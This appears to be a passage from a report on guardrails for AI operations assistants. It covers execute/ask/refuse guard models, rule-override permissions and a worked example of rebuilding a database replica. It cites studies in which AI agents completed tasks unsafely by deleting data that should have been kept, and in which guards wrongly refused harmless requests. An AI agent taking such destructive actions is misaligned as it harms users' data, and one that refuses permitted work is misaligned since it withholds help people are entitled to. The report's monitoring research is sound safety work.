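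If the filter displays a warning instead of withholding the advice, the share of destructive recommendations avoided becomes rw + (1 − r)k, where w is the share of correct warnings that people obey. Suppose the filter has 76% recall, people obey 90% of its correct warnings, and they catch 65% of the destructive recommendations it misses. They then avoid 84 of 100 destructive recommendations, compared with 92 if the filter withholds what it flags. Warnings let eight more through, but they don't hide good advice that the filter flags by mistake.

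### Execute, ask or refuse

A trained model can replace fixed tiers for deciding which cases need a person. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small, four-billion-parameter guard model to give one of three verdicts on each action that an AI agent proposes. They defined fourteen criteria for these verdicts.

| Verdict | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Execute | The action only reads data; it makes one bounded change; an earlier step has already settled which target is meant; or it is a routine edit, such as renaming, that may break links |
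| Ask | An important detail is missing; authority is unclear; the effect is large and irreversible; the target is ambiguous; or nobody has checked the assumed state |
| Refuse | The action leaks data, tampers with audit records, steals credentials, targets a person for harm, or attacks the availability of a service |

The "ask" criteria fit poor operational advice well. "Restart the server" has an ambiguous target if there are two servers, and restarting a replica without checking the main database assumes an unverified state. The "refuse" criteria mostly describe attacks. A mistaken but well-meant recommendation to delete pg_xlog would probably come under "large and irreversible", so the three-way guard would refer it to a person. The guard therefore still depends on the reviewer to catch mistakes like this, and the reviewer might approve them.

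The guard gives probabilities p_E, p_A and p_R to execute, ask and refuse. It refuses if p_R is the largest. Otherwise, it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes only if q reaches a threshold that the organisation sets. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, q is 0.625, so a threshold of 0.68 produces a question and a threshold of 0.60 lets the action run. Changing the threshold never cancels a refusal. The best balance of errors came at 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

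Chen and colleagues collected 9,203 records of agents' steps. About half came from live copies of eight business applications, including code hosting, team chat and medical records, and the rest came from five existing benchmarks. The researchers used 7,767 records for training and 1,436 for testing. Two language models labelled each step against the fourteen criteria, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

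| Model | Correct verdicts | Refused when it should | Asked when it should execute | Executed when it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 rarely asked unnecessary questions, but it let through more than half of the actions it should have asked about. Safety Sentry kept both errors low, but it had the advantage of training on thousands of labels from the same criteria, while the other models had only a prompt. On an email service excluded from its training, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 percentage points to under five, and it asked unnecessary questions in 16.5% of the cases where it should have executed the action.

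The published scores imply that about 9% of Safety Sentry's refusals in the main test were wrong. In that test, 28% of steps warranted refusal. The share of wrong refusals would be higher in operations where a smaller proportion of steps warrant refusal, so a model's refusal should not count as a hard block.

The guard took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent. Under AWS's guidance, Safety Sentry would rank below fixed rules, because it reads the record of the agent's work, which can contain untrusted text. It also reads notes about what the user has authorised, and in a small test, contradictory or outdated notes lowered its accuracy from 87% to 81%.

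### Can approval override a rule?

Rules are only warnings if anyone who can approve advice can also override all of them, but a wrong rule that nobody can override can prolong an outage. An organisation can avoid both problems by setting different override permissions for different rules, as in the example below.

| Type of rule | Example | Who may let one case through | Who may change the rule |
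|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Restarting a service in business hours | The engineer, who records a reason | The team that runs the service |
| Second approver | Wiping one of two database copies | Another qualified engineer, who checks separately | The head of the database team |
| Emergency procedure | Opening a firewall during an outage | The person leading the response, for a limited time | The heads of operations and security together |
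| Hard block | Deleting the only verified copy of live data | Nobody | The data's owner and the security team, outside any incident |

A hard block should depend on a condition that staff can change safely. For example, a rule against deleting the only copy of some data stops applying once someone has made and tested another copy, so the engineer needs no exception. Staff have no safe way to lift a block on the word "delete", so they will look for a way around it.

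Hospitals have experience with these differences. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which a clinician can usually dismiss by acknowledging it, from a hard stop, which prevents an order from going ahead. Some hard stops, which this report would call second-approver rules, allow the order after the clinician consults an expert such as a pharmacist.

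Requiring a conversation can make overrides rare. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a study by Procop and colleagues in which doctors had to telephone the laboratory to order a duplicate of any of more than 1,200 tests. They overrode only 3% of the alerts, compared with 69% at the English hospital. But repeating a laboratory test is seldom urgent, and the 3% figure does not show whether some doctors gave up on tests they needed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment.

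A second-approver rule becomes a hard block if the expert who must approve does not answer the phone. AWS recommends a time limit on every request, after which the request goes to another reviewer or a safe default applies, typically blocking the operation. During an outage, blocking the operation may do harm. For each rule, the organisation should decide in advance whether an unanswered request leads to the emergency procedure or to a refusal.

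AWS also allows standing permissions, in which a reviewer approves a routine operation once and later requests go through automatically. It recommends making each permission revocable and limiting it to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource. Permission to restart web-3 could qualify, but permission to restart anything would remove human review from a whole class of actions.

Neither the assistant nor a person who wants an exception at three in the morning should be able to rewrite the rule. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a safer way to update the rules of a system that protects AI agents. Developers or security analysts periodically review misclassified cases and decide whether each one reflects a product change, a new user need or an attack, rather than automatically adding every observation to the rules. An operations team could review overrides in the same way, because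 a rule that people override every week is probably wrong.

### What to do with flagged advice

A flag can lead to several responses, and withholding the advice is the most drastic.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The advice meets a hard block | The engineer loses a correct fix or never learns that advice existed |
| Warn | The action may be right and the reader can judge it | The reader ignores the warning |
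| Ask for the missing limit | The action is reasonable but unbounded | The assistant invents a limit |
| Rewrite into a bounded version | A standard safe form exists | The new version no longer solves the problem |
| Escalate | The decision needs knowledge or authority that the reader lacks | Nobody answers in time |

When a filter withholds advice, it should at least notify the engineer and show which rule applied and whom to call. The engineer then knows that advice was withheld, without seeing the dangerous command.

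The assistant may not improve its advice when asked for a missing limit, although asking requires nothing of the engineer. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested this on an agent that operates a desktop computer. It made 45 new tasks by adding hazards to 40 ordinary ones that the agent could complete. One task was to clear the YouTube history in a browser. The added hazard was other history entries that the agent had to preserve, so clearing everything would finish the task but lose data.

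A guard model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewed each proposed action. When it blocked one, it returned a reason, and the agent could retry from the same point up to twice. The run ended after a third rejection.

| Outcome of 45 tasks | No guard | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after failed retries | 0 | 2 (4.4%) |

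The feedback turned one unsafe run into a safe one. The guard also stopped another unsafe run and one that had previously been safe. These small differences could be due to chance.

The main weakness seems to have been detection. The guard judged 79.9% of 324 separate actions correctly, but all the models tested did much worse on actions from the tasks with added hazards. A guard that fails to detect that the agent is about to delete unrelated history gives no feedback. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well an assistant responds when the detector correctly finds a missing limit. It still supports a fixed number of retries, since an assistant that has failed three times is unlikely to be worth more of an engineer's time during an outage.

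A softer approach is to warn the model before it answers. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that reads a user's question and puts a short explanation of any concern in front of it. The main model reads both before answering, and the user need not see the warning.

The guard correctly labelled 95.1% of harmless questions and 86.0% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 recognised more of the harmful questions (96.1%) but only 57.1% of the harmless ones, so a system that refused everything it flagged would turn away many ordinary users. The extra step added about 2% to the response time when one question in 1,000 was harmful, and 8% to 10% when one in ten was.

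Huang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without the warnings.

| Who wrote the warning | Type of question | Answer with warning preferred | Answer without warning preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained guard | Noisy text, such as misspellings | 63.1% | 34.3% |
| The trained guard | Questions that test honesty about the model's limits | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | Noisy text, such as misspellings | 39.5% | 59.1% |
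| GPT-4o | Questions that test honesty about the model's limits | 54.5% | 44.1% |

GPT-4o's warnings made the answers to noisy questions worse, so an unsuitable warning can be worse than none. These comparisons covered harmless questions, so they do not show that soft warnings prevent dangerous answers. The honesty result still matters for operations, because an assistant that admits it has not measured a table is less likely to invent a row limit. A guard could add a note such as "You have no current readings from this server" to an engineer's question.

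Less evidence supports rewriting the advice. Rewriting is safest when a program uses a template that experts have tested, such as replacing "delete the directory" with "rename the directory and delete it after a day". The engineer should be able to see that a program changed the advice and, unless a hard block applies, compare it with the original.

### One recommendation through all the layers

In this invented example, an online shop runs its database on two servers, a primary (db-1) that handles orders and a replica (db-2). The replica was offline for a day, and the primary has since discarded log files that the replica needed to catch up. At three in the morning, an engineer asks an assistant what to do. It answers, "Stop PostgreSQL on the replica, delete its data directory and copy the data again from the primary."

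This advice is correct but drastic. A filter that hid every deletion would leave the shop without a working replica.

1. **Before display.** The hard block forbids deleting the only verified copy of live data. A program confirms that db-1 accepts a test write and that last night's backup restored correctly, so the block does not apply. But the advice does not name a server, require a check of the primary, or provide a way back. The filter returns it to the assistant with these three gaps and allows two retries.

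The first retry passes: "Confirm that db-1 accepts writes. On db-2 only, stop PostgreSQL and rename the data directory. Copy the data from db-1. Delete the renamed directory after db-2 has run normally for a day." A program checks that db-2 has enough disk space for both directories.

2. **Beside the advice.** The engineer sees the new version, with a link to the original and facts that software took from the servers: "db-2 will be unavailable for about two hours. db-1 accepted a test write at 03:05."

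3. **Approval.** Taking one of two copies out of use requires a second approver. A colleague queries db-1 from a separate account and decides without knowing what the engineer decided. Both approve. The approval covers these exact commands on db-2, once, within 30 minutes.

4. **At the point of execution.** The engineer has two windows open and pastes the commands into the one connected to db-1. The bastion host finds no approval for that server and refuses them. When the engineer uses the correct window, the host repeats the test write on db-1 and lets the commands through.

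5. **Inside the target system.** The storage system takes hourly snapshots of both servers and keeps them for 48 hours. Database administrators cannot delete them.

The snapshots matter if the bastion host is down and the engineer uses emergency access. Running the revised commands on db-1 would take the shop offline until someone renamed the directory back. Running the original commands there would delete the live data, and the newest snapshot could be missing up to an hour of orders.

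The layers still miss that the copy has no rate limit. It reads the whole database from db-1 at full speed, which slows the shop until the engineer sets a maximum rate. The next morning, the head of the database team makes a maximum rate a required field for any recommendation to rebuild a replica.
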